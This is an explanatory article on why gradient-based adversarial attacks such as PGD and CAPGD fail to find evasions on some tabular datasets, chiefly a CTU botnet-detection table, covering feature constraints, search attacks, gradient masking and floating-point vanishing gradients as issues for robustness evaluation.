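# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks fail on some tabular datasets, and what that implies for robustness evaluation

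## How a gradient attack produces a robustness number for a tabular model

In tabular data, each row is a record, such as a loan application, card payment or network connection, and each column is one of its attributes. Banks, hospitals and network operators train classifiers on such tables to assign each row to a class, such as fraudulent or legitimate. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone alters a row to get a wrong one. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model and counting the rows it still classifies correctly. Many standard attacks use the model's gradient to decide how to alter an input, and they rarely fail against ordinary image classifiers. On some tables they fail completely, even when a search without gradients defeats some of the same models. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found this with a botnet-detection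 dataset in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024).

Gradient attacks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a finished model, not its training data or parameters. For example, someone who runs a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might pad or delay its traffic until a detector lets it through. An adversarial example is a changed input that the model gets wrong, although it got the original right, and that lies within a set distance of the original, called the perturbation budget, ε. The value of ε is meaningful only for a given scaling of the features and a given norm, which is a rule for measuring distance. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes under the Euclidean norm (L2), and the largest change to any single feature under the maximum norm (L∞).

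### Step, project, repeat

A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the true class falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and treats the loss as a function of the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per feature, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if only that feature changed slightly. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest from that input.

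Take a detector with two features, a and b, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one score for malice:

$$z = 4a + 2b - 3$$

The detector flags a record when its score z is above zero. A malicious record at a = 0.6, b = 0.5 scores 0.4, so the detector flags it. The gradient of the score is (4, 2), with length √20, or about 4.47. Because the record is malicious, the loss rises as z falls, so the attacker steps against the gradient of the score. A step of length 0.2 lowers z by 0.2 × 4.47, or about 0.89. This moves the record to about (0.42, 0.41), where it scores about −0.49 and the detector no longer flags it. Feature a moves twice as far as b because the score is twice as sensitive to a.

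For a model this simple the attacker can also work out the shortest route to the threshold, 0.4 / 4.47, or about 0.09. With a Euclidean budget smaller than that, no attack of any kind can succeed on this record. A neural network offers no such shortcut, because its gradient changes from place to place and one long step may end somewhere useless. So attackers take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write essentially as

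$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input after t rounds, y is its true label, L is the loss and α is the step size. The function sgn replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so the step doesn't change a feature whose entry is exactly zero. If the step takes the input outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. The next round starts from the resulting point. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. With a single step of size ε, the loop reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method.

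The sign version suits the maximum norm. On the toy detector, a sign step of 0.2 moves both features by 0.2 and lowers the score to −0.8. The score falls further than before, but the point also moves 0.28 in Euclidean distance, so a budget of 0.2 allows different changes under the two norms. For Euclidean budgets, attackers usually step along the gradient itself, either rescaled to a fixed length, as in the worked example, or unscaled. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic update in the unscaled form, where a small gradient produces a small step. On the toy detector with a Euclidean budget of 0.3, a second Euclidean step of 0.2 would put the record 0.4 from its starting point, so the projection pulls it back to 0.3, where the score is about −0.94.

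Many versions begin at a random point inside the budget. According to *TabAttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on tables (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), this helps PGD escape local optima, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. For each of five images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this and related experiments, they conjectured that no other attack limited to gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

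PGD is also fast when it works. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), it needed a median of three iterations to fool an undefended image network. But both findings come from images, and neither guarantees that a tabular model's loss has the same convenient shape.

### What the count proves

Once the attack has run on every test record, the evaluator counts. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. For an attack A, a classifier c and n test records,

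$$\mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : c(A(x_i)) = y_i\,\}$$

The quantity that people actually want is stricter:

$$\mathrm{RA}^{*}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : c(x') = y_i \text{ for every allowed } x' \text{ around } x_i\,\}$$

The attack produces one changed version of each record, while the second definition covers every allowed version. If the model classifies a record correctly under every allowed change, it must also do so under the one the attack produced, so the measured figure, RA_A, is an upper bound on the true one, RA*.

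Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 records correctly and an attack flips 300 of these. The measured robust accuracy is 65%. The model is definitely not robust on the 300, because the attack found a counterexample for each. For the remaining 650, the evaluator knows only that this attack, with this number of steps, didn't find one. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to 65%.

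Trying every allowed change is infeasible for all but very small networks, so Doldo and colleagues, like most researchers, settle for the upper bound. Uesato and colleagues point out that loss on a held-out test set may be too high or too low by chance but is right on average, whereas a weak attack always underestimates the worst-case loss and so makes the model look more robust than it is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, which no list of failed attacks can establish.

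The gap between this upper bound and the true robust accuracy depends on the attack. On a dataset of phishing addresses, Simonetto and colleagues tested one network with two attacks under the same budget. Its robust accuracy was 91.9% under an earlier gradient attack, which alone would have made it look robust, but 10.9% under CAPGD, a stronger attack they developed.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proofs. Verification software can sometimes prove that no change within the budget alters a given prediction, and the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound. Without any proofs, the lower bound is zero. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and two colleagues (2026) certify 36% of inputs for a network that reads handwritten digits, and the upper bound is 48%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

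The upper bound also holds only if the attack's output is an allowed input. If an evaluator counts changed records that could never occur as successful attacks, the measured robustness can drop below the true value. This is rarely a problem with images, since a slightly altered image is usually still a valid input.

### What a table adds

*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) lists what sets tables apart: numbers mixed with categories, a different range of values in each column, missing entries, columns the attacker cannot change, and interactions between columns that determine which combinations make sense. The different ranges make it hard to set one budget for all columns. If income runs from 0 to 200,000 euros and age from 18 to 90, a budget of 1 in raw units permits a change of one euro or one year. After rescaling both columns to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 permits 20,000 euros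 or 7.2 years. The choice of scale therefore affects which changes the attack can make, which is why *CaFA* (2025) argues for standardised distances. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) calls the usual norms ill-defined when a table mixes types of feature. Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless chose the Euclidean norm, with ε = 0.5 on every dataset, as the most established option and one that can handle both numbers and categories.

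Even after rescaling, a small change to a tabular input can change its true label. In an image, a small perturbation budget more or less ensures that the true label stays the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose status goes from employed to unemployed. Only one attribute has changed, but a model that now refuses the loan is probably correct.

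Then there are the rules that a real record must satisfy, its feature constraints. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, devised a small formal language for writing them down, and the 2024 work sorts them into four kinds:

- Immutability: the attacker cannot change the column at all. A date of birth is one case, and a record held by a credit bureau is another.
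- Boundaries: the column has a lowest and a highest possible value, such as 0 and 120 for age.
- Type: the column holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories, and a changed value has to be of the same type.
- Feature relationships: the value in one column limits or fixes the value in another.

A changed input that satisfies every constraint is a valid example. For a dataset of Lending Club loans, the 2021 work identified 94 boundary conditions, 19 immutable features and 10 relationships, seven of them non-linear. One of the ten relationships is the repayment formula, which ties the monthly instalment to the loan amount, interest rate and term. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the record violates this formula. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench* that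 a fraud detection system can reject such a record before it reaches the model. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid output as a failed attack, so the measured robustness remains a true upper bound.

Formally, the constraints shrink the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to a record x:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\,\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \models \Omega\,\}$$

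Ω stands for the whole list of constraints, and the symbol before it means "satisfies". A smaller set of valid examples can actually make a model more robust. Suppose that the attacker of the toy detector cannot change feature a. The only usable gradient entry is then 2, so a step of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.4, exactly to the threshold. Although the detector has not changed, the record is now safe against any budget below 0.2, up from 0.09. So when an attack fails on a heavily constrained table, one possible explanation is that few valid adversarial examples exist.

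### Other attacks, and gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient attacks such as PGD change an input by following the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that input, so they need access to the model's internals. Search attacks such as MOEVA, the genetic algorithm behind the botnet result, need only the model's outputs. They propose changed inputs, score them by querying the model and keep the best, within a search budget that limits the number of iterations or queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changed inputs on a substitute model and then tries them on the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute on the outputs of an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images they had built on the substitute.

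The same work named a category of defences "gradient masking". The term now covers any condition in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist, and two years later it turned out to describe much of the research on defending image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing or wrong, changed at random between runs, or vanished or exploded over a very long chain of computation. Where a component had no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but used a smooth approximation of that component to compute the gradient. With this and two other repairs, they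 broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part, under the conditions each defender had set. Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion that year by estimating gradients from queries to the model, which reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 75% to below 10%. Researchers still check for masking, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds it in one of a range of models by comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack.

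Athalye and colleagues observed that some defences mask gradients unintentionally, and an undefended tabular model might do so too. An attack on tabular data can also fail when the gradient correctly leads to an input that the model misclassifies, but the input violates a constraint and so does not count. In both cases, the reported robust accuracy equals the accuracy before the attack, as it does when the model really is robust.

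## The botnet dataset on which gradient attacks found nothing

The CTU dataset describes legitimate and botnet traffic on the campus network of the Czech Technical University in Prague. Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea built the table from the raw CTU-13 recordings by aggregating packets, bytes and connection times for each of a list of common ports, the numbered channels that programs use to exchange data. The table has 756 features, with about 143,000 rows for training and 55,000 for testing. Only 0.74% of the rows are botnet traffic.

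An attacker can change 432 of the features, subject to 360 constraints. Simonetto and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint. Under the first, a botnet operator can increase the number of connections, adding traffic as camouflage, but cannot decrease it. The second comes from the way networks operate. For example, a packet cannot exceed 1,500 bytes.

### Five detectors and five attacks

For the 2024 experiment, Simonetto and colleagues trained five neural networks designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism for weighting some parts of the input more than others. RLN penalises each weight separately, which leaves a very sparse network. STG learns gates that switch whole features on or off. VIME first learns from unlabelled rows, partly by filling in missing values. On these tasks, all five perform about as well as XGBoost, a popular method based on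 decision trees.

The attacks started only from botnet rows that the model already detected, since undetected traffic doesn't need to be disguised. Botnets make up 0.74% of the 55,000 test rows, or about 407 rows. The "clean" accuracy in this experiment is the share of those rows that a model detects before any attack. It ranges from 95.1% to 97.8%, so each attack had between 387 and 398 rows to work on, depending on the model. All the CTU percentages below are therefore botnet detection rates and don't include false alarms on legitimate traffic.

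Every attack had a Euclidean budget of ε = 0.5. Three of the five attacks follow gradients. LowProFool takes 20,000 small steps and favours changes to features that look unimportant. CPGD is PGD with a penalty for broken constraints, and CAPGD is a more adaptive version of CPGD; both took ten steps. The other two attacks use search. BF\* explores a graph of possible changes, and MOEVA evolves candidates over 100 generations. MOEVA creates 100 new candidates per generation, so it makes about 10,000 queries to the model for each row.

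Robust accuracy on CTU, in percent, came out as follows. LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD share a column because their results were identical:

| Model | Clean | Each gradient attack | BF\* | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

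All fifteen gradient results equal the clean accuracy. Each row accounts for a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, so even one success per run would be visible. Simonetto and colleagues also ran four weakened versions of CAPGD, each without one of its components. On the other datasets, nearly every removal made the attack worse in at least one case. On CTU, the full attack had no successes, so removing a component could not make it worse.

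TabNet is the most informative case because the gradient attacks failed on it even though valid adversarial examples existed for every detected row. MOEVA found one within the budget for each of the roughly 391 rows. TabNet also falls to 0.0 at ε = 0.25 under CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the rows that survive, so the examples exist even within half the budget.

VIME shows the same pattern less strongly. MOEVA evaded it on a little over half of the botnet rows, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. On RLN, MOEVA gained less than four points. None of the five attacks changed the results for TabTransformer or STG, and it's impossible to tell from the table alone whether the attacks failed or the models are robust.

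### More steps, more distance, more generations

The attacks may have needed larger budgets. Simonetto and colleagues varied three budgets on CTU, one at a time: the distance ε, the number of CAPGD steps and the number of MOEVA generations. They ran these tests with CAA, so each figure reflects CAPGD and MOEVA together.

Increasing the number of CAPGD steps from 5 to 100 did not change the figure for any model. This test is uninformative for TabNet, however, because MOEVA had already evaded it on every row, so an improvement in CAPGD could not show. TabNet's result, the most striking in the table, therefore rests on gradient runs at the standard settings.

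The other two budgets mattered for some models and not for others. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA, with ε = 0.5 in the first four columns and 100 generations in the last three:

| Model | 50 gen. | 100 gen. | 200 gen. | 1,000 gen. | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
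| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 56.1 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RLN's accuracy changes the most. At 100 generations, it keeps 94.0% accuracy and looks almost as robust as TabTransformer. Allowing ten times the distance doesn't help the attacker, but doubling the number of generations reduces RLN's accuracy to 24.1%, and running ten times as many reduces it to zero. There were adversarial examples within the original distance budget, but MOEVA hadn't run long enough to find them. An evaluator who stopped at the standard settings would have reported that RLN was robust, based on five different attacks.

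An earlier version of the study, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), suggests that MOEVA's success depends on the total number of queries. It tested MOEVA alone on three of the five architectures. Doubling the number of candidates per generation lowered RLN's robust accuracy to 30.3%, about the same as doubling the number of generations. Doubling both, for about 40,000 queries per row, lowered robust accuracy to 1.0% for RLN and 1.3% for VIME, but TabTransformer stayed at 95.3%.

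TabTransformer's accuracy does drop to 86.5% at ε = 5, a loss of about 36 rows. CAA ran both CAPGD and MOEVA, so the published figure doesn't show which attack succeeded on those rows. If it was CAPGD, this would be the only gradient success on CTU, at ten times the standard distance.

The remaining model, STG, stays at 95.3% in every cell. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the tests raised either the distance or the number of generations, never both, and RLN's results show that extra distance helps little when the search ends too early. STG could still be truly robust here, because its gates can switch features off entirely. If the remaining features are mostly among the 324 that an attacker cannot change, no attack can change the output much, and the gradient is close to zero in every column the attacker can change. This is a guess, but anyone with the trained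 model could check it by listing the open gates.

### What counts as a success

Invalid outputs count as failed attacks. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *TabularBench* that the evaluator replaces each invalid output with the original row, which the model classifies correctly.

TabNet's unchanged 96.1% accuracy is therefore ambiguous. CAPGD may never have found a change that made TabNet misclassify a botnet row, or it may have found one for every row, but always with a packet size or connection count that no real network could produce.

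The 2024 results don't separate the two. For an older network, Simonetto and colleagues did so in 2021, when they introduced CPGD and the original version of MOEVA, then called MoEvA2. That network was a plain one with three hidden layers. It detected 389 botnet rows, and the attacks had a much larger budget of ε = 4. The table shows the percentage of those rows for which each attack produced a misclassified output, a valid output within the budget, and an output that was both:

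| Attack | Misclassified | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then a constraint solver | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CPGD | 17.57 | 0 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Plain PGD fooled this network on every row, so the network had no robustness by the usual standards of image research. None of PGD's outputs counted as valid adversarial examples, however, because each broke at least one constraint. When a mathematical solver searched for a valid record near each output, it found one for every row, but the network classified all the repaired records correctly.

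CPGD adds constraint penalties to the loss so that it can fool the network and satisfy the constraints at once. It fooled the network on only 17.57% of rows and still produced no valid output. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 penalty terms, whose gradients can point in different or even opposite directions. CPGD's success rate was still zero after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 iterations. MoEvA2's success rate depended on its search budget, much as MOEVA's did later. It was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000.

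For one CTU network, then, PGD found misclassified examples, but they were invalid. The same may not be true of the five later networks, which have different architectures and were attacked with a budget of 0.5 instead of 4. PGD may well reach a misclassification at the larger distance but not at the smaller. The 2021 work reports similar overall success rates (the last column) for budgets from 0.5 to 8, but it gives the misclassification rate only for ε = 4.

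In the 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues also ran each attack without giving it the constraints, so that it optimized only for raising the model's error. CPGD and CAPGD again left accuracy on CTU unchanged. It is still unclear whether they found no misclassifications or only invalid ones, because the evaluation seems to have kept rejecting invalid outputs in these runs. On the Lending Club loans, both attacks lowered accuracy when given the constraints and had no effect without them, which is hard to explain otherwise.

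In the same runs, MOEVA reduced VIME's accuracy to 40.8% when it knew the constraints, but only to 95.0% when it didn't. On RLN the figures were 94.0% and 97.4%. A search that ignores the constraints thus does almost as badly on CTU as the gradient attacks do, so avoiding gradients is not enough for an attack to succeed on this dataset.

In the 2023 study, attacks transferred from one architecture to another also failed against all the CTU models, even when the attacker had the full training set.

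In August 2024, Simonetto and colleagues again published CTU figures in their TabularBench comparison, apparently for the same five models. The figures under CAA are within 0.1 points of the earlier ones. All of these CTU results, from 2021 to 2024, come from overlapping teams led from the University of Luxembourg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The same attacks on other tables

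If gradient attacks were simply bad at tables, CTU would be unremarkable. Simonetto and colleagues ran the same five attacks, with the same ε, on three more datasets: URL, the phishing addresses; LCLD, the Lending Club loans; and WiDS, records of intensive-care patients in which the task is to predict survival. Each entry below gives robust accuracy under CAPGD and then under MOEVA, with the clean accuracy in brackets:

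| Model | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 10.9 / 18.2 (93.6) | 27.1 / 10.7 (69.5) | 48.0 / 59.2 (75.5) |
| RLN | 12.6 / 23.6 (94.4) | 0.2 / 0.8 (68.3) | 61.8 / 67.7 (77.5) |
| VIME | 56.3 / 56.5 (92.5) | 2.6 / 24.1 (67.0) | 51.4 / 59.4 (72.3) |
| STG | 72.6 / 58.2 (93.3) | 55.5 / 55.4 (66.4) | 65.1 / 68.8 (77.6) |
| TabNet | 19.3 / 17.5 (93.4) | 6.3 / 0.8 (67.4) | 10.2 / 13.9 (79.7) |

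CAPGD has the lower figure in ten of the fifteen cases, including all five on WiDS, although a couple of the differences are negligible. The widest gap in its favour is for VIME on LCLD, where CAPGD leaves 2.6% and MOEVA leaves 24.1%. CAPGD is also much faster, taking between one and eight seconds per model on these datasets, compared with 48 to 165 seconds for MOEVA. This is why CAA runs CAPGD first, and that order made CAA faster than MOEVA alone on all fifteen of these models. On CTU, it made CAA slower than MOEVA alone for every model, because CAPGD took a few seconds and removed no rows.

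The architecture can't be the whole explanation either, because CAPGD easily finds adversarial examples against TabNet on all three of these datasets but none on CTU.

Comparing the four datasets cannot show why gradient attacks found nothing on CTU, because the datasets differ in too many ways at once. The number of constraints is an obvious possible explanation, since CTU has 360, against 14 relationships for URL, about 30 for WiDS and around ten for LCLD. But CTU also has far more features than the others, 756 compared with 186 for WiDS and 63 for URL, and by far the fewest positive rows.

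The LCLD results also show that accuracy can stay unchanged only because the attack is weak. Under CPGD, all five LCLD models kept exactly their clean accuracy, just as on CTU, but CAPGD reduced one of them to 0.2% and another to 2.6%. Even a small change to CPGD can have a large effect. The version in the 2023 study rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, whereas the formula in the 2024 paper doesn't. The 2023 version reduced RLN's accuracy on LCLD from 68.1% to 1.9%. On URL it reduced the same architecture's accuracy to 21.7%, compared with 92.8% in 2024. The CTU figures were the same under both versions. Tiny gradients can make an attack with unscaled steps fail, but rescaling fixes that problem, so tiny gradients alone probably don't explain the CTU results.

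CAA also became worse at finding adversarial examples on LCLD when ε rose from 1 to 5. Measured robust accuracy increased from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG and from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer. True robust accuracy can never rise with ε, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows.

TabularBench adds a fifth dataset, which contains features of Windows programs, some of them malicious, and has 24,222 columns but only seven constraints between features. The combined attack, CAA, lowered accuracy by at most two points on any of the five models. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since RLN on CTU also looked robust before MOEVA had more generations. CTU is useful because the search attack proved that there were adversarial examples for the gradient attack to find. The malware result lacks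 such proof because both attacks failed.

### Near-zero success without any constraints

Gradient attacks can also fail on tabular data when their outputs aren't checked against any constraints. TabAttackBench tested five gradient attacks on eleven public datasets, none of which is CTU. PGD, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without the random start) limit the largest change to any feature. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the classification. The targets were a logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers. Any misclassified output counted as a success, whether or not such a record could exist.

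The attacks' success rates varied widely across datasets. On Electricity, which has 14 columns, every attack did well, and even Carlini–Wagner succeeded almost 100% of the time on three of the four models. On the census dataset Adult and the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, the three attacks that limit the largest change to any single feature clearly beat the other two. On some of the purely numerical datasets, Carlini–Wagner did barely better than random noise.

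The most surprising failures involve logistic regression, the simplest model in the comparison. On two of the datasets, phoneme and jm1, the Carlini–Wagner attack didn't change a single feature. Logistic regression has a linear score, like the toy detector with features a and b, so its gradient should be an ideal guide for the attack. He and colleagues also found logistic regression the most vulnerable of the four models on numerical data, so these models weren't hard to fool. The more likely cause is the attack's configuration, which allowed only ten rounds of ten optimisation steps.

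On a breast-cancer dataset, a larger ε sometimes made the attacks on one of the transformers less successful, much as on LCLD. He et al. suggest that the attacks may fit one part of the boundary between the classes too closely, or that the transformer may mask its gradients. The test set has only 114 rows, so a handful of them could account for part of the effect.

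## Flat loss surfaces and vanishing gradients

A gradient attack needs a slope to follow, and a neural network can fail to provide one even if its loss is differentiable everywhere. The simplest case is a network with a single logit z, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability p that a record is malicious:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For a malicious record, with label y = 1, this works out as log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose derivative with respect to z is −e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or p − 1. For a legitimate record, with y = 0, the loss is log(1 + eᶻ) and its derivative is p. Both derivatives equal p − y, so by the chain rule

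$$\nabla_x L = (p - y)\,\nabla_x z$$

The first factor of the gradient is a single number, the model's error on the record. The second has one entry per feature and gives the direction. If either is zero, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in. Attacks start from records that the model classifies correctly, so the error is already small, and it shrinks as the model's confidence grows.

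### Errors that round to zero

Suppose someone multiplies the toy detector's score by 50, so that z = 200a + 100b − 150. Every record's score stays on the same side of zero, so the detector makes the same decisions as before. The flagged record at a = 0.6, b = 0.5 is still only 0.09 from the threshold. But its logit rises from 0.4 to 20, and its error becomes

$$p - 1 = -\frac{1}{1+e^{20}} \approx -2.06\times10^{-9}$$

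Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a probability of 0.999999998 rounds to exactly 1. Subtracting the label of 1 then leaves 0, so every entry of the gradient is 0 and PGD doesn't move the record. This rounding starts at a logit of about 17.

When the output is near 0, this problem arises only at logits of much larger magnitude, because 32-bit floating-point numbers are far denser near 0 than near 1. A legitimate record with a logit of −20 has an error of 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit numbers can represent. In a one-logit network, confident detections therefore lose their gradient well before records confidently classified as legitimate do. This matters for attacks on a detector because they start from detected records.

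A tiny gradient is easier to deal with than a zero one. Without the rounding, the gradient in this example would be about (−4 × 10⁻⁷, −2 × 10⁻⁷), and an unscaled step along it would barely move the record. A sign step replaces the gradient with (−1, −1), while rescaling the gradient to length 1 gives (−0.89, −0.45), the direction that worked on the original detector. Neither remedy helps when the gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and every multiple of a zero vector is zero.

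A loss that skips the sigmoid does help. If the loss for a malicious record is simply −z, its derivative with respect to z is −1 however confident the model is, and the gradient is (−200, −100). For networks with one logit per class, the equivalent is the margin loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true one. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) also divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by 50 doesn't change the loss. Standard DLR can't be used on a two-class botnet or fraud detector without modification, because there is no third logit. Dividing by the gap between the two logits instead doesn't work, because the ratio is then always 1 or −1 and its gradient is zero.

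*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the logits according to the gap between the top two. In the simpler version of this method, the gap becomes 1, which gives a two-class model an error of about 0.27, too large to be lost to rounding. The paper compares several losses on 30 defended image classifiers. On one, robust accuracy was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with the margin loss. On the other 29, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR changed robust accuracy by less than three points, and sometimes raised it. Severe failures of this kind seem rare, at least among defended image models.

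In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of over-confidence directly on a classifier of film reviews. They multiplied the trained model's logits by a large constant, which does not change its predictions. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When they generated the attacks on a copy with its confidence scaled back to a realistic level and used them on the over-confident model, accuracy returned to 17.8%. TextFooler chooses words by their effect on the predicted probability and uses no gradient, so over-confidence can also hinder attacks that search without gradients.

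### Zero gradients on ballots

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements of gradients that are exactly zero in undefended models. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They ran PGD against three of them, starting from 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles, and checked whether the largest entry of the gradient was exactly zero. For ResNet-20, a standard image network trained only on clear marks, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a smaller network, SimpleCNN, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones. For a linear model, it was not zero for any image.

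To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. ResNet-20 has two logits, so its error has two entries. For the first mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the true class rounded to 1, which made the first entry zero. The second entry, the probability of the wrong class, should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the result was zero. For the second mark, the logits were only 36.6 apart and the second entry was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the gradient did not vanish. The gradient of a network with two logits therefore disappears when the gap between them reaches nearly 90, while that of a network with one logit disappears when the logit reaches about 17.

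They then replaced cross-entropy with the numerator of DLR, which is simply the margin loss. The attack was APGD, the adaptive version of PGD from which CAPGD takes its step-size rule. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four budgets under the maximum norm:

| Model and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
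| | Modified DLR | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | Modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| | Modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 58.4 | 0 |

With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero and the 100% for ResNet-20 is certainly wrong. But at 4/255, the same network keeps 100% robust accuracy under both losses. Zero gradients made the original attack useless there too, but the repaired attack also found no adversarial examples, so zero gradients alone don't show that a better attack would succeed.

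The arithmetic is the same for tables as for images, and the tasks are similar. The CTU detectors and the ballot classifiers are both undefended two-class models with high accuracy on their tasks. The logits may differ in size, however, because that depends on the network and its training. Simonetto and colleagues report robust accuracies for the CTU models but not logits or gradient sizes, so floating-point zeros remain a plausible but unmeasured cause of attack failure on those models.

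### Easy data and rare botnets

Data that are easy to separate tend to produce large logits. Multiplying the toy detector's score by 50 reduced the loss on the flagged record from 0.51 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ without improving any decisions. Once a network classifies every training record correctly, scaling up the weights in its final layer lowers the loss on every record, so the logits keep growing until training stops or a penalty on the weights limits them.

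Class imbalance is a less convincing cause. A model that used only the base rate of botnet traffic in CTU, 0.74%, would give every row a logit of about −4.9. A shift in that direction makes the model more confident about legitimate traffic, but it moves botnet rows, which the attacks start from, towards the threshold. Imbalance could still matter indirectly, because the training set has only about 1,060 botnet rows, with 756 features each, and a flexible network can probably fit so few rows perfectly.

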